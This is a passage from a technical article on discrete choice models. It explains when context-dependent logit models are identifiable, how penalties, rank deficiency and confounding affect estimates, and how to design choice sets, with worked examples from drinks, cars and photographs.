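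The bracketed term before the sum is the log-odds when only i and j are on offer. Each further option k shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the set, whereas in the LCL the shifts shrink as the set grows. In a plain logit, all the shifts are zero.

In the drinks market, adding Pepsi divides the odds of Coke over 7-Up by 50, and adding Sprite multiplies them by 50/45. The CDM predicts that adding both makes the odds 1 to 45, which matches the table. The same calculation works for the other five pairs of drinks. The CDM therefore reproduces this market exactly, with 11 parameters instead of 17.

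### Three options, five equations

Seshadri and colleagues also use their example of three options, A, B and C, with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, to show a more extreme reversal. In pairs, A gets 11% against either B or C, while B and C are equally popular. A's share rises from 11% to 80% when the third option is added, which could not happen in a population of people who each obey IIA.

The three pairs and the triple give five independent equations:

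u_AB − u_BA = −2.09

u_AC − u_CA = −2.09

u_BC − u_CB = 0

u_AB + u_AC − u_BA − u_BC = 2.08

u_BA + u_BC − u_CA − u_CB = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the fourth gives u_AC − u_BC = 4.17, so adding C multiplies the odds of A over B by about 65. The other shifts follow in the same way. The equations determine all six numbers up to a common constant, and Seshadri and colleagues fix the constant by making the numbers sum to zero. The first column of numbers below shows the result, and the second shows a plain logit written as a CDM.

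| | Fits the pairs and the triple | Fits only the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of B on A, and of C on A | 0.69 | −0.70 |
| Effect of A on B, and of A on C | 2.78 | 1.39 |
| Effect of B on C, and of C on B | −3.48 | −0.70 |
| A's share when all three are on offer | 80% | 6% |

Both columns give the same probabilities for all three pairs, so an analyst who had seen only pairs could not choose between 80% and 6%. The triple alone would not be enough either, since it gives two equations for five unknowns.

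With three options, the parameters are identifiable if all four choice sets are observed. But the CDM then has five free parameters to match five independent log-ratios, so it can fit any pattern of choices, and a good fit is no evidence that the model is true. With four options, there are 17 independent log-ratios and 11 parameters, which leaves six predictions that could fail.

### Which choice sets are enough?

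The CDM is linear in its parameters once the probabilities are written as log-ratios, so the exact condition is again about rank. Each option i in each choice set C gives one row of the design matrix. Multiplying the log-ratio by |C| clears the fractions and leaves only whole numbers in the row:

- |C| − 1 in the columns for the effects on i of the other options in C,
- −1 in the columns for the effects on those other options, including the effect of i,
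- 0 everywhere else.

**A CDM with n options is identifiable if and only if this design matrix has rank n(n − 1) − 1.**

The rank can't be higher, because the common constant never affects the probabilities.

Seshadri and colleagues also prove a condition that requires no computation:

**A CDM is identifiable if the data contain all choice sets of two different sizes, at least one of which is neither 2 nor n.**

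If the two sizes are 2 and 3, the proof is short. The log-odds of choosing i over j are u_ij − u_ji when only those two are offered, and adding a third option k shifts them by u_ik − u_jk. These differences determine all the parameters up to the common constant.

Suppose instead that the sizes are 3 and 6. Going from three options to six adds three options, and the log-odds of i over j change by the total of their three shifts. To separate the shifts, we use the triples to find how much they differ. Replacing k with another option m in the triple {i, j, k} gives the difference between the shifts of k and m. We can then calculate each shift from the total and the differences.

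Such a replacement requires a set that contains i, j and a third option, and leaves out at least one other. Pairs have no third option and the full list leaves nothing out, so from these sets alone the analyst learns only the total shift of the other n − 2 options. For the four drinks, they would give nine equations for 11 parameters. With three options, n − 2 is 1, so the total is the single shift we want. This is why the example of A, B and C passes the rank test even though the theorem on two sizes doesn't cover it.

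A different kind of model also requires choices from both pairs and triples. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models every choice as influenced by two mental systems, one of which ranks the options deliberately. Pairwise choices mix the two influences, but the deliberate ranking can be inferred from how the relative probability of two options changes when a third is added. Choices from all pairs and triples are enough to predict choices from every larger set.

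### Why one size is never enough

Seshadri and colleagues prove that no CDM is identifiable from choice sets of a single size. For pairs, the log-odds are u_ij − u_ji, the difference between the two options' effects on each other, so adding the same number to both effects doesn't change the choice probabilities. We can do this separately for every pair, which is the same as adding any symmetric matrix to the parameters. Enough varied pairs can determine all the parameters of an LCL, but in a CDM each pair has two parameters of its own and supplies only one equation.

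For a size s between 3 and n − 1, the undetermined directions are less obvious. Choose any number a_i for each option, and add

a_i + (s − 1)a_k

to every u_ik. In a set of size s, option i has s − 1 competitors, so its utility rises by (s − 1)a_i plus s − 1 times the sum of the other options' numbers. That is s − 1 times the sum over the whole set, which is the same for every option. In effect, an option becomes more attractive but helps each of its rivals by the same amount.

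(The appendix to the CDM paper gives a simpler direction, in which only a_i is added to u_ik. That direction does change the probabilities. The theorem still holds for the full CDM, but the paper's extension of it to simplified, low-rank CDMs relies on the same step when the sets have a middle size.)

If a shop always stocks exactly three of the four drinks, two CDMs with different parameters can give the same choice probabilities for every selection the shop offers, but different probabilities when customers choose from two drinks or all four.

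| Drinks on offer | Market in the first table | Another CDM |
|---|---|---|
| Any three | as in the first table | exactly the same |
| Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up, Sprite | 49%, 1%, 45%, 5% | 25% each |
| Coke, 7-Up | 50%, 50% | 2%, 98% |
| 7-Up, Sprite | 90%, 10% | 99%, 1% |

The shop's data are compatible with any shares for the full list. One day with all four drinks in stock and enough customers would be enough to estimate those shares. The analyst could then calculate the shares for pairs too, even if the shop never offered them. The log-odds of Coke over 7-Up in a pair are the log-odds when Pepsi is also available, plus the log-odds when Sprite is also available, minus the log-odds when both are. This gives log-odds of zero, which is the correct 50% share.

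The calculation also shows that few sets of a second size are needed. In a set of size t, the change described above adds (t − s)a_i to the utility of option i, apart from an amount common to the whole set. The unknown numbers a_i therefore behave like the scores in a plain logit. If the data contain all sets of one middle size, the CDM is identifiable exactly when the sets of other sizes form a connected comparison graph. With ten options, all 120 triples and nine of the 45 pairs are enough, provided the nine pairs link the options in a chain.

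### Blades and chests

The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims introduced in 2016 for games and sports, consists of nothing but pairs. Each player i has two vectors, a blade b_i for attack and a chest c_i for defence. In one version, the log-odds that i beats j are

b_iᵀc_j − b_jᵀc_i

Seshadri and colleagues point out that this model is a CDM restricted to pairs, with u_ij = b_iᵀc_j. The model is not identifiable, so the vectors b_i and c_j can't be interpreted unless the analyst adds a penalty or some other rule to choose among the vectors that fit equally well.

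Rock, paper, scissors shows how misleading the vectors can be. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) describes an arrangement where each player's blade vector equals the chest vector of the player it beats, so Rock's blade equals Scissors' chest. If the three chests are unit vectors spaced equally around a circle, each player wins its favourable match with log-odds of 1.5, or 82% of the time.

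Suppose we add each player's own chest vector to its blade. This adds c_iᵀc_j to both terms of the log-odds, where it cancels, so no probability changes. But because the three chest vectors sum to zero, Rock's blade is now directly opposite Paper's chest. From the same matches, an analyst who plotted the original vectors might conclude that Rock is especially good at attacking Scissors, while one who plotted the new vectors might conclude that Rock is especially bad at attacking Paper.

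Pairwise choices do determine the difference u_ij − u_ji for each pair. These differences form an antisymmetric matrix. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) models that matrix directly, assuming that a few underlying dimensions can approximate it. This avoids splitting each difference into two numbers that the data can't separate.

### Learning from missing products

Shops and hotels have another kind of data, in which the available products vary because some sell out. In the Halo MNL, from *A Customer Choice Model with HALO Effect* (Yousefi Maragheh, Chronopoulou and Davis, 2018), each product j has a baseline utility μ_j when everything is in stock, and the absence of product i changes this utility by α_ij. Customers can also leave without buying, which always has utility zero. With N products, the model has N² parameters.

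Yousefi Maragheh and colleagues' first sufficient condition is that the data include the set of all products and, for every product, a set in which only that product is missing. When every product is available, the log of the ratio of purchases of product j to customers who leave without buying is μ_j. When only product i is missing, this log ratio is μ_j + α_ij, so subtracting the first from the second gives α_ij. The condition also requires each choice set to appear at least twice, which they say is slightly stronger than necessary.

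These N + 1 sets give exactly N² equations, so none is redundant. The same design works for a CDM, where all products may affect each other and there needn't be an option to leave. With 20 options, the full set gives 19 equations and the 20 sets that omit one option give 18 each, for a total of 379, which equals the number of free parameters. The drawback is that every set contains at least 19 options. For a CDM with three options, the design uses the triple and the three pairs, the same sets as in the example of A, B and C.

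The second condition suits a shop that doesn't restock. Products sell out one at a time, so the analyst can see how each product's absence affects the products that are left, but not how it affects products that sold out earlier. The theorem therefore assumes that these unobserved effects are all zero, which removes half of the α parameters.

Yousefi Maragheh and colleagues note that if a product never sells out, the analyst can't estimate the effect of its absence, even though there may be one. This problem arises under either condition.

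### How features let options share parameters

In a CDM, u_ik affects choices only when options i and k are both on offer, so every pair of options must appear together at least once. With 100 restaurants, a CDM has 9,899 free parameters, and a new restaurant adds 200. An LCL with three features has 12 parameters however many restaurants there are, because each restaurant helps to estimate the same weights and context effects.

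The advantage of having features is easiest to see in a plain logit. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, consider four options described by two features, where the only comparisons are (0, 0) with (1, 1) and (0, 1) with (1, 0). Without the features, nothing connects the two pairs, so the analyst can't compare options across them. With the features, the first comparison gives the sum of the two weights and the second gives their difference, so the analyst can solve for both weights and calculate the utility gap between any two of the four options.

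Under Li and Xu's general condition, the weights are identifiable exactly when every weighted sum of the features with at least one nonzero weight varies within at least one connected cluster of the comparison graph, so a connected graph is neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying them.

This sharing works only if the features capture what matters to people's choices. If two restaurants have the same features, an LCL gives them the same utility in any choice set and the same effect on other restaurants. A CDM can give them different utilities and effects, but it needs separate parameters for each restaurant.

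An analyst might try to get the best of both by using an LCL with an indicator feature for each item, which is 1 for that item and 0 for every other. In a choice set of size s, the score of item i is then

θ_i + (1/s)(A_ii + Σ_{k∈C, k≠i} A_ik)

The mean of item i's indicator is 1/s in every set of s items that contains item i. If every set has the same size, θ_i and A_ii appear only in the sum θ_i + A_ii/s, so the analyst can't separate them. The same problem arose with SUVs in the car survey, but adding a third option doesn't help here, because a set of three different items contains item i only once and the mean is always ⅓.

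Sets of different sizes remove this ambiguity, but two others remain. The n indicators sum to 1 for every item, so the mean feature vectors can't meet the necessary condition of affine independence. Dropping one item's indicator solves that problem and leaves n(n − 1) parameters. But the n items are then affinely independent with n − 1 features, so the rank is one too low, as with the four restaurants.

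For four items, the model has 12 parameters after one indicator is dropped.

| Choice sets in the data | Rank with indicators | Rank of the CDM |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6 | 6 |
| All triples | 8 | 8 |
| All sets of two or more | 11 | 11 |

The CDM has full rank in the last row because it has one fewer redundant parameter. Indicators only encode the items' names as numbers, so the analyst can't use them to learn about one item from choices among others.

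### Fewer parameters, or far more

With 1,000 products, there are about a million pairwise effects, too many to estimate separately. One can instead assume that a few hidden dimensions generate them. In *Modeling Choice via Self-Attention*, Ko and Li (2023) give each product a score, α_i, and two short vectors of r numbers, U_i and V_i. The effect of product k on product i is U_iᵀV_k. With r = 5, the model needs 11,000 numbers for 1,000 products. Ko and Li show that the model is equivalent to a neural network with a single self-attention head, the component language models use to weigh the words in a text against each other.

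They prove that estimating all the effects for m products without this assumption takes at least on the order of m² purchases. With it, on the order of r·m·log m purchases are enough for the likelihood to have a peak close to the true effects. The theorem requires assortments that vary randomly, with every product sometimes present and sometimes absent. It does not rule out other peaks.

The theorem concerns the effects, and the hidden vectors are less well determined. Doubling every U_i and halving every V_i leaves all the effects unchanged. Ko and Li remove this ambiguity with a penalty on large values. Adding the same vector w to every U_i does change the effects, because the effect of product k on each product changes by wᵀV_k. But all the utilities in an assortment then change by the same total, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The penalty selects one set of effects here too,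 though not necessarily the true one.

*DeepHalo* goes in the opposite direction and adds effects that involve several other options at once. Its neural network has a setting for how many can act together. Individual terms of the expansion are not identifiable without extra constraints, so *DeepHalo* measures *relative* effects, which describe how a group of options T changes the log-odds between two others, j and k. If T contains one option, its relative effect is the shift u_jt − u_kt from the CDM. If T contains two, the effect is

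(log-odds with both) − (log-odds with only the first) − (log-odds with only the second) + (log-odds with neither)

This measures how much the shift from two options together differs from the sum of their separate shifts. It is zero for every pair of drinks in the cola market, because the CDM fits that market exactly.

Each extra option in T doubles the number of choice sets in the calculation. To recover all the relative effects on a single pair, the data must contain every choice set that includes the pair, which means 256 sets for ten options and 262,144 for 20. Recovering every effect on every pair requires all possible choice sets, 1,013 for ten options and more than a million for 20. Limiting how many options can act together greatly reduces the number of choice sets needed. With ten options, the 165 pairs and triples are enough for pairwise effects, and adding the 210 sets of four covers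 the joint effects of two options.

A neural network will produce a relative effect whether or not the data determine it, because it returns probabilities even for choice sets that nobody faced. One of *DeepHalo*'s experiments simulated 80 choices from each of the 15,504 possible sets of 15 options out of 20. It was designed to test whether deeper networks could fit these choices closely, and they did. But every set had the same size, so the data can't identify a CDM or any larger model that contains it. The effects inside those networks would therefore have been partly arbitrary.

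Another experiment shows the problem in a trained network. The simulated choices contained no joint effects of more than two other options. An ordinary neural network, with no limit on how many options could act jointly, fitted them well, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.091. But when the researchers extracted its effects and kept only those of up to two other options, the figure rose to 0.764. The network had used effects of more than two to correct errors in the simpler ones. *DeepHalo*, limited to effects of up to two other options, reached 0.092.

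*Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* finds that when people differ in taste, finitely many choice sets need not reveal how their tastes vary. This also applies when each type of person's choices are modeled by a transformer, the kind of network behind language models.

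## What happens when real data fail the condition or barely meet it?

Tomlinson and Benson computed the rank of the linear context logit's design matrix for 20 real datasets. It was full in 16 of them.

| Dataset | Features | Options per set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 social networks (whom to contact next) | 6 | varies | 42 of 42 |
| Sushi (favourite of ten random kinds) | 6 | 10 | 42 of 42 |
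| Expedia hotel searches | 5 | up to 38 | 30 of 30 |
| Compactness of districts, six features | 6 | 2 | 42 of 42 |
| Compactness of districts, all features | 27 | 2 | 368 of 756 |
| Cars, first survey | 4 | 2 | 16 of 20 |
| Cars, second survey | 7 | 2 | 34 of 56 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 21 | up to 6 | 449 of 462 |

An analyst can still fit the model to the last four datasets, and the software will return a value for every parameter, but the data determine only some of those values.

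### Where the missing dimensions went

In the second car survey, one of the three body-type features (sedan, SUV and hatchback) appears to be redundant. Dropping it would leave six features and 42 parameters without losing any information, so the redundancy accounts for 14 of the 22 missing dimensions. Five of the remaining six features have only two levels, and each of these removes one more dimension when people choose between two cars. Another dimension is missing because no car is both a sedan and an SUV. The last two may be missing because the survey used few different cars.

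That is also a problem in the first survey. According to its documentation, the *Car Preference Dataset*, it used ten cars and asked about all 45 pairs. The log-odds for a pair are the difference between two scores plus a term that depends on the antisymmetric matrix K. Ten cars have only nine independent score differences, and K has six free entries when there are four features, so the matrix that maps the parameters to the log-odds should have rank at most 15. The published rank of 16 may be due to rounding error. Software finds the rank by computing the matrix's *singular values* and counting those above a tiny threshold. These values measure how much the log-odds respond when the parameters move one unit in each of several perpendicular directions. Rounding can push a value that should be zero above the threshold.

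The survey of alternative-fuel cars has a less obvious redundancy. One of its features is whether the car is electric, and another is that feature multiplied by whether the respondent went to college. Ecdat's *Stated Preferences for Car Choice* lists college as a characteristic of the respondent, so its value is the same for all six cars on offer. For respondents who went to college, the two features are identical, and for everyone else the second is always zero. Three context effects therefore change the scores in the same way, and the data determine only their sum: the effect of the first feature on the second, the effect of the second on the first, and the effect of the second on itself. Redundancies of this kind, including those for methanol cars and short commutes, account for 11 of the 13 missing dimensions.

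The district survey probably had too few different pairs for a model with 27 features, which needs at least 756.

### Counting degrees of freedom

Tomlinson and Benson test for context effects by comparing how well an LCL and a plain logit fit the same choices. Their statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. Even if context has no effect, the LCL fits slightly better by chance because it has more parameters. In a large sample, the statistic then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter, so each extra parameter adds 1 to the statistic on average. The published tests use d² degrees of freedom, one for each entry in A.

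This count is too high when the rank is deficient. Changing the parameters in an undetermined direction leaves every choice probability the same, so it can't improve the fit, even by chance. The right count is the difference between the ranks of the two models' design matrices. For the first car survey that is 16 − 4 = 12.

| Dataset | Statistic | Published degrees of freedom | Published p-value | Difference in ranks | Recomputed p-value |
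|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, first survey | 16 | 16 | 0.44 | 12 | 0.19 |
| Cars, second survey | 20 | 49 | 1.0 | 28 | 0.86 |
| Districts, 27 features | 367 | 729 | 1.0 | 341 | 0.16 |

The recomputed columns assume that the plain logit loses only the redundant body-type feature. If the true rank for the first car survey is 15, that survey's p-value is 0.14.

None of the three results becomes significant, but the change matters for the districts. With six features, the same 5,376 choices give a statistic of 297 on 36 degrees of freedom, which is overwhelming evidence against the plain logit. With 27 features, the published p-value of 1.0 suggests that something is wrong with the test, not that there is no context effect. If the statistic really had 729 degrees of freedom, chance alone would put it at about 729, with a standard deviation of 38, and the reported 367 is far below that. If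 the published rank is too high here as well, the correct p-value is lower than 0.16.

The recomputed p-values are still approximate. The test assumes independent choices, but each respondent in these surveys answered many questions. It also assumes that both models reached their best fit. On simulated data from a plain logit, Tomlinson and Benson got a statistic of −25. The statistic can't be negative when both models are at their best fit, because the LCL includes the plain logit as a special case. They explain that the LCL had not converged when training stopped.

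Even with a correct parameter count, a test can be unreliable if the sample is too small for the number of parameters. Seshadri and colleagues simulated choices among six items under IIA, then tested IIA against two larger models. Against a CDM, the test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended. Against the universal logit, it rejected IIA far too often unless the sample was large, even though they had counted only the parameters that the observed choice sets could determine.

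### What a penalty chooses

Tomlinson and Benson write that their ridge penalty identifies the model in every dataset, and Seshadri and colleagues say the same of any ridge penalty on a CDM. They mean only that the penalised fit has a single solution, which doesn't show that the data determine the parameters.

A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the measure of misfit. If the multiple is tiny, the estimate is the *minimum-norm solution*, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the parameter settings that fit the choices equally well. This estimate depends on how the analyst represented the features.

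The florist's three choice sets all had a mean of one extra lily, so the data can't separate the effect of the mean number of lilies from the base weights. The penalty splits the total equally between them, because an equal split minimises the sum of squares. If the florist measures lilies from one instead of from zero, the mean becomes zero in every set. The effect of the mean then has no influence on the fit, so the penalty sets it to zero.

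| | True value | Ridge, lilies measured from zero | Ridge, lilies measured from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mean lilies on the rose weight | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effect of mean lilies on the lily weight | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lily weight in a set with mean (1, 4) | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

All three columns predict the same choices from the florist's sets. Moving the zero point changes A when the fit includes a penalty, but not otherwise. Here, neither penalized fit recovers even the sign of the effect of lilies on their own weight.

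A lasso penalty, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, may not produce a unique answer. If the florist measures lilies from zero, any effect on the rose weight between 0 and 0.5 gives the same total penalty, because the penalty on the context effect rises by as much as the penalty on the base weight falls. Tomlinson and Benson apply a lasso penalty to A alone, to see which context effects remain nonzero, and they use it on the network datasets, which have full rank. On the florist's data, the same method would set both effects of lilies to zero, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that lilies have no effect.

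For a CDM fitted to pairs, the ridge solution has a simple form. It sets u_ij, the effect of option j on option i, to half the log-odds of choosing i over j. The shift in the log-odds of i over j when k joins them is then

u_ik − u_jk = ½ [(log-odds of i over k) + (log-odds of k over j)]

Seshadri and colleagues suggest that this may be the best one can hope for from pairs alone, because it uses the pairwise comparisons with k to predict k's effect in a triple. But it gives odd predictions for people who obey IIA. If their pairwise log-odds are differences between fixed scores, adding up the effects in a set of size s multiplies every log-odds by s/2. The predicted log-odds are correct for pairs, but 1.5 times their true size for triples and five times their true size for sets of ten.

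In the earlier example of options A, B and C, a plain logit and another CDM fitted the same pairs, but the plain logit gave A 6% of the choices from the triple and the other CDM gave it 80%. The ridge solution gives A 2%. An analyst who wants to assume IIA unless the data show otherwise should penalise only the departures from a plain logit, which would give A 6%.

### The odd photograph out

Seshadri and colleagues relied on a ridge penalty in a study of 120 nature photographs. People saw three photos at a time and chose the one least like the other two, a task that Heikinheimo and Ukkonen had introduced in 2013. IIA is not a reasonable assumption here, because whether a photo stands out depends on the other two. A beach stands out next to two mountains, but not next to a mountain and another beach.

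Every choice set has three options, so the data can't identify a CDM. There are also too few sets. A CDM for 120 photos has 14,279 free parameters, but the 3,355 triplets in the data give at most 6,710 independent equations. The data leave more than half of the dimensions undetermined, and the penalty alone determines the estimates in those dimensions.

The study also fitted low-rank CDMs, in which each photo has one short vector for its role as an option and another for its role as context. These predicted held-out choices better than the full CDM, which did better than a plain logit and mixtures of logits. With two numbers per vector, the model has at most 476 degrees of freedom, so the low-rank assumption provides much of the constraint on the parameters that the data can't.

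Good predictions for new triplets don't show that the parameters are right, because the parameters can change in ways that affect only choices from pairs or larger sets. The ridge penalty doesn't fully determine the vectors either. Rotating all of them together changes neither their lengths nor their dot products, so the axes of a plot of the vectors have no meaning. Rotation also preserves the angles between vectors. Seshadri and colleagues point out that, for most photos, the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions, so a second copy of a photo would make the first less likely to be chosen, which fits the task.

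### What the data still determine

A rank-deficient dataset can still answer many questions. The florist with means on a line doesn't know the base weight on lilies or the effect of lilies on it, but does know their sum, 0.1. The effects of roses are fully determined too. The general rule comes from linear algebra:

**A weighted sum of the parameters is determined exactly when its list of weights is a weighted sum of the rows of the design matrix.**

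These lists make up the matrix's *row space*. Every undetermined direction is perpendicular to the row space, so moving the parameters in that direction doesn't change the sum.

The same rule applies to predictions, because the log-ratios in a new choice set are weighted sums of the parameters. To check whether the data determine these log-ratios, the analyst adds the new set's rows to the design matrix and recomputes the rank. If the rank stays the same, every parameter setting that fits the data gives the same prediction for the new set. The florist can predict choices from any set of bouquets that averages one extra lily, including bouquets that nobody has seen.

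An estimate can be large even when the data barely determine it. In the survey of alternative-fuel cars, two of the five largest entries of A are the effects of SUVs and of sports cars on the weight for station wagons, at 0.89 and 0.86. When Tomlinson and Benson refitted the model with only one context effect at a time, each of these two came out at almost 1, but the fit was no better than a plain logit's. Since the log-likelihood is concave, it must be nearly flat between zero and the estimate, so all values in that range fit about equally well. The effect of trucks on the weight for trucks came out at 0.83 in the same kind of test, but it improved the fit enormously.

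### When the rank is full, but only just

The café can recover the weight on sugar and its dependence on context from two pairs of lemonades with different means. Let m₁ and m₂ be the mean sugar in the pairs, and let s₁ and s₂ be the standard errors of the two estimated weights. The context effect A is the change in the weight divided by the change in the mean, so its standard error is

√(s₁² + s₂²) / (m₂ − m₁)

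Suppose 1,000 customers choose from each pair. If one pair has lemonades with 0 and 2 spoonfuls and the other has lemonades with 2 and 4, the pairs' means are 2 apart and the standard error of A is about 0.024. That is small compared with the true value of −0.3, so the café can estimate A well. If the second pair instead has lemonades with 0.1 and 2.1 spoonfuls, the café can still estimate each weight about as precisely as before. But the means are now only 0.1 apart, and the standard error of A is about 0.5, which is too large for the café to tell whether A is positive or negative.

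The rank is 2 in both cases, but dividing the gap by 20 makes the standard error 20 times larger. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the café needs about 400 times as much data to regain the same precision, or 400,000 customers per pair.

Singular values show how close the data are to failing the condition, even when the rank is full. With one row per pair, the smaller singular value falls from 0.59 to 0.05. In the corresponding direction, A rises while θ falls by about the same amount, which hardly changes the weight on sugar when the mean is near 1. The café can therefore still estimate the weight well at that mean, but it can only poorly estimate how the weight would change at other means.

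Seshadri and colleagues prove a bound for the CDM that shows the same dependence. With n options and m recorded choices, the expected squared distance between the maximum-likelihood estimate and the true parameters is at most

2(n(n − 1) − 1) / (m λ₂ κ²)

The bound's numerator is twice the number of free parameters. In the denominator, κ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. It approaches zero if the effects can be so large that some choices become almost certain, so the theorem assumes a limit on their size. λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/m, where X is the design matrix for the log-ratios, with a block of rows for every recorded choice. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero because adding a constant to every parameter doesn't change the choice probabilities. If the data don't identify the CDM, λ₂ is also zero and the bound is infinite. Otherwise, λ₂ is the smallest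 nonzero eigenvalue and measures how well the data constrain the least-constrained direction in parameter space, like λ in the bound for the salient feature model.

Since X has rows for every recorded choice, λ₂ depends on how often each set appears as well as on which sets appear. For three options, λ₂ is about 0.044 if the three pairs and the triple are equally common. It is about 0.005 if only 1% of customers face the triple and the rest are spread evenly over the pairs. X has the same rank in both cases, but under the bound, the second case needs about nine times as many choices for the same accuracy.

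In simulations with six items, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/m, as the bound predicts. Seshadri and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound, so another estimation method might do better.

Real data with full rank can also have weak directions. In the sushi data, the estimated effect of availability on the weight for maki rolls is 0.24 when the model includes all 36 context effects, the second largest of them. When it is the only context effect in the model, the estimate is 0.04 and the effect barely improves the fit. Tomlinson and Benson treat such a drop as a sure sign that there is no effect.

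### Designing better choice sets

For a CDM, the full list of options plus every list that leaves one out gives exactly enough equations, but this design nearly fails the condition. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (Yu, Ma and Zhao, 2026) tested it in simulations and found that it generally uses data inefficiently, because removing one item has a small effect that is hard to detect. In an LCL, removing option i from a list of n moves the mean, x_C, by (x_C − x_i)/(n − 1). With 20 options, that is one nineteenth of the option's distance from the mean.

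Yu and colleagues propose a design with much larger differences between sets. Each item gets a binary code, such as 000 to 111 for eight items. Each digit defines two choice sets, one containing the items with a 1 in that position and the other containing the items with a 0. Together with the full list, this makes seven sets for eight items. Any two items i and j differ in at least one digit, so some set contains i without j, and the analyst can see how i sells when j is missing.

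With the same number of sets, this design reduced prediction error by up to 5.5% compared with random sets, across several choice models that did not match how the simulated customers chose. When the model did match, the reduction was up to 16.9%. With large samples, random designs could do better if they used more distinct sets.

Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, used the design for 21 days with 70 million users. Half of them saw every type of contest. The other half were split into 14 groups, each of which saw about half of 72 contest types. Dream11's managers checked each list by hand, which would have been impractical with hundreds of lists.

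The theory behind the design covers the nested logit, in which items belong to groups of close substitutes. It does not cover the LCL or the CDM, but we can check the design against the conditions for those models. The two sets for a digit together contain every item exactly once, so the mean of the full list lies on the line between their means, and each digit adds only one new direction. The 15 lists at Dream11 therefore have at most eight affinely independent means, enough for an LCL with at most seven features. They give at most 561 independent equations, far fewer than the 5,111 free parameters of a CDM for 72 contest types.

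### Checking a dataset before fitting

An analyst can find most of these problems before collecting any choices.

1. **Build the matrix from differences within choice sets.** Centre the features and put them on comparable scales first, because singular values depend on units. The documentation of econirl, a Python package for estimating preferences from behaviour, warns against checking the rank of the raw features, since a feature that is constant within each choice cancels out.

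2. **Compute all the singular values as well as the rank.** JuliaStats' *Rank deficiency in mixed-effects models* points out that software can only assess the numerical rank, which may differ from the theoretical one. A clear gap between the singular values near zero and the rest is more reliable than a default threshold. To allow for sample size, repeat each set's rows once for every person who will see it.

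3. **Inspect the directions that belong to the zero and near-zero values.** Each is a list of d² + d numbers, and the large entries show which parameters the data can't separate. If several values are zero, the software may return mixtures of simpler directions. Removing one suspicious feature at a time and recomputing the rank can help to untangle them.

4. **Check whether the missing directions matter.** If the aim is to predict choices from particular sets, add their rows and see whether the rank rises.

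5. **Add choice sets that respond to the missing directions.** Write such a direction as a matrix A₀ and a vector θ₀, as if it were a setting of the parameters. A new set C helps if (θ₀ + A₀x_C)ᵀ(x_i − x_j) is nonzero for some two of its options, and a larger value helps more. For the florist, this means a set whose mean number of lilies isn't one.

6. **If new sets are impossible, drop or merge parameters.** In the second car survey, the analyst can remove one body-type feature, and replace each two-level feature's base weight and self-effect with a single parameter. If a penalty is still necessary, refit the model with a different zero point for the features. An entry of A that changes substantially owes its value at least partly to the penalty.

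## Does a recovered context parameter prove a context effect?

Full rank guarantees that only one matrix A in a linear context logit (LCL) fits the choice probabilities, but not that context produced them. A curved utility function can look like a context effect in pairwise data, and causes other than context can produce a nonzero A even in larger choice sets.

### Cats, dogs and a fish

One such cause is choice set confounding, which arises when people's preferences influence which options they see. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson illustrate it in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* with people choosing a pet from a cat, a dog and sometimes a fish. A quarter are cat people, who choose the dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose it 75% of the time. Adding the fish doesn't change these rates, because nobody wants it. But cat people see the fish with probability ¼,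 and dog people with probability ¾.

| | Cat and dog | Cat, dog and fish |
|---|---|---|
| Cat people who face this set, as a share of everyone | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| Dog people who face this set, as a share of everyone | 3/16 | 9/16 |
| Observed share choosing the dog | 1/2 | 7/10 |
| Share choosing the dog if everyone faced this set | 5/8 | 5/8 |

An analyst who can't tell cat people from dog people sees even odds between the cat and the dog when the fish is absent, and odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the dog when it is present. A context-dependent random utility model (CDM) represents this as a shift of log(7/3) = 0.85 in the log-odds, and the two choice sets determine that shift uniquely. More data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the fish's real effect, which is zero. If everyone saw the fish, 62.5% would choose the dog, not 70%.

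Testing the model on held-out data wouldn't expose the error, because the same people would still see the same kinds of sets. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson simulated choices among 20 items and varied how strongly the sets depended on each person's tastes. As that dependence grew, models that ignored those tastes got better at predicting held-out choices from the same source but worse at predicting choices from random sets.

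Confounding can occur only if people differ both in their preferences and in their chances of facing each set. If either is the same for everyone, the observed shares equal the true averages.

### What confounding can imitate

Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson prove that **when choice sets depend on the person, the resulting confounding can produce any choice probabilities from a mixture of people who each obey independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** The proof uses a separate group of people for each choice set. Each group faces only its own set and has fixed utilities that reproduce the probabilities in that set.

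The cola market has 11 choice sets, so 11 groups of people, each seeing a different set, can reproduce its data exactly even if no one's preferences respond to context. For example, one group sees only Coke and 7-Up and likes them equally, while another sees only Pepsi, Coke and 7-Up and hardly ever wants Coke. Choices therefore can't prove a context effect without information about the people or about how they came to face their sets.

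This construction is artificial, but a much more natural one leads to the LCL. Suppose the café's staff know each customer's taste and choose lemonades to suit it. Customers have fixed weights x_a, which follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ₀. Each customer sees k lemonades whose features follow a normal distribution with mean x_a and covariance Σ. The menu is then a noisy measurement of the customer's taste, and the best guess of that taste is a weighted average of μ and the menu's mean feature vector x_C. This guess has the form θ + A x_C, with

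θ = (1/k) Σ (Σ₀ + Σ/k)⁻¹ μ

A = Σ₀ (Σ₀ + Σ/k)⁻¹

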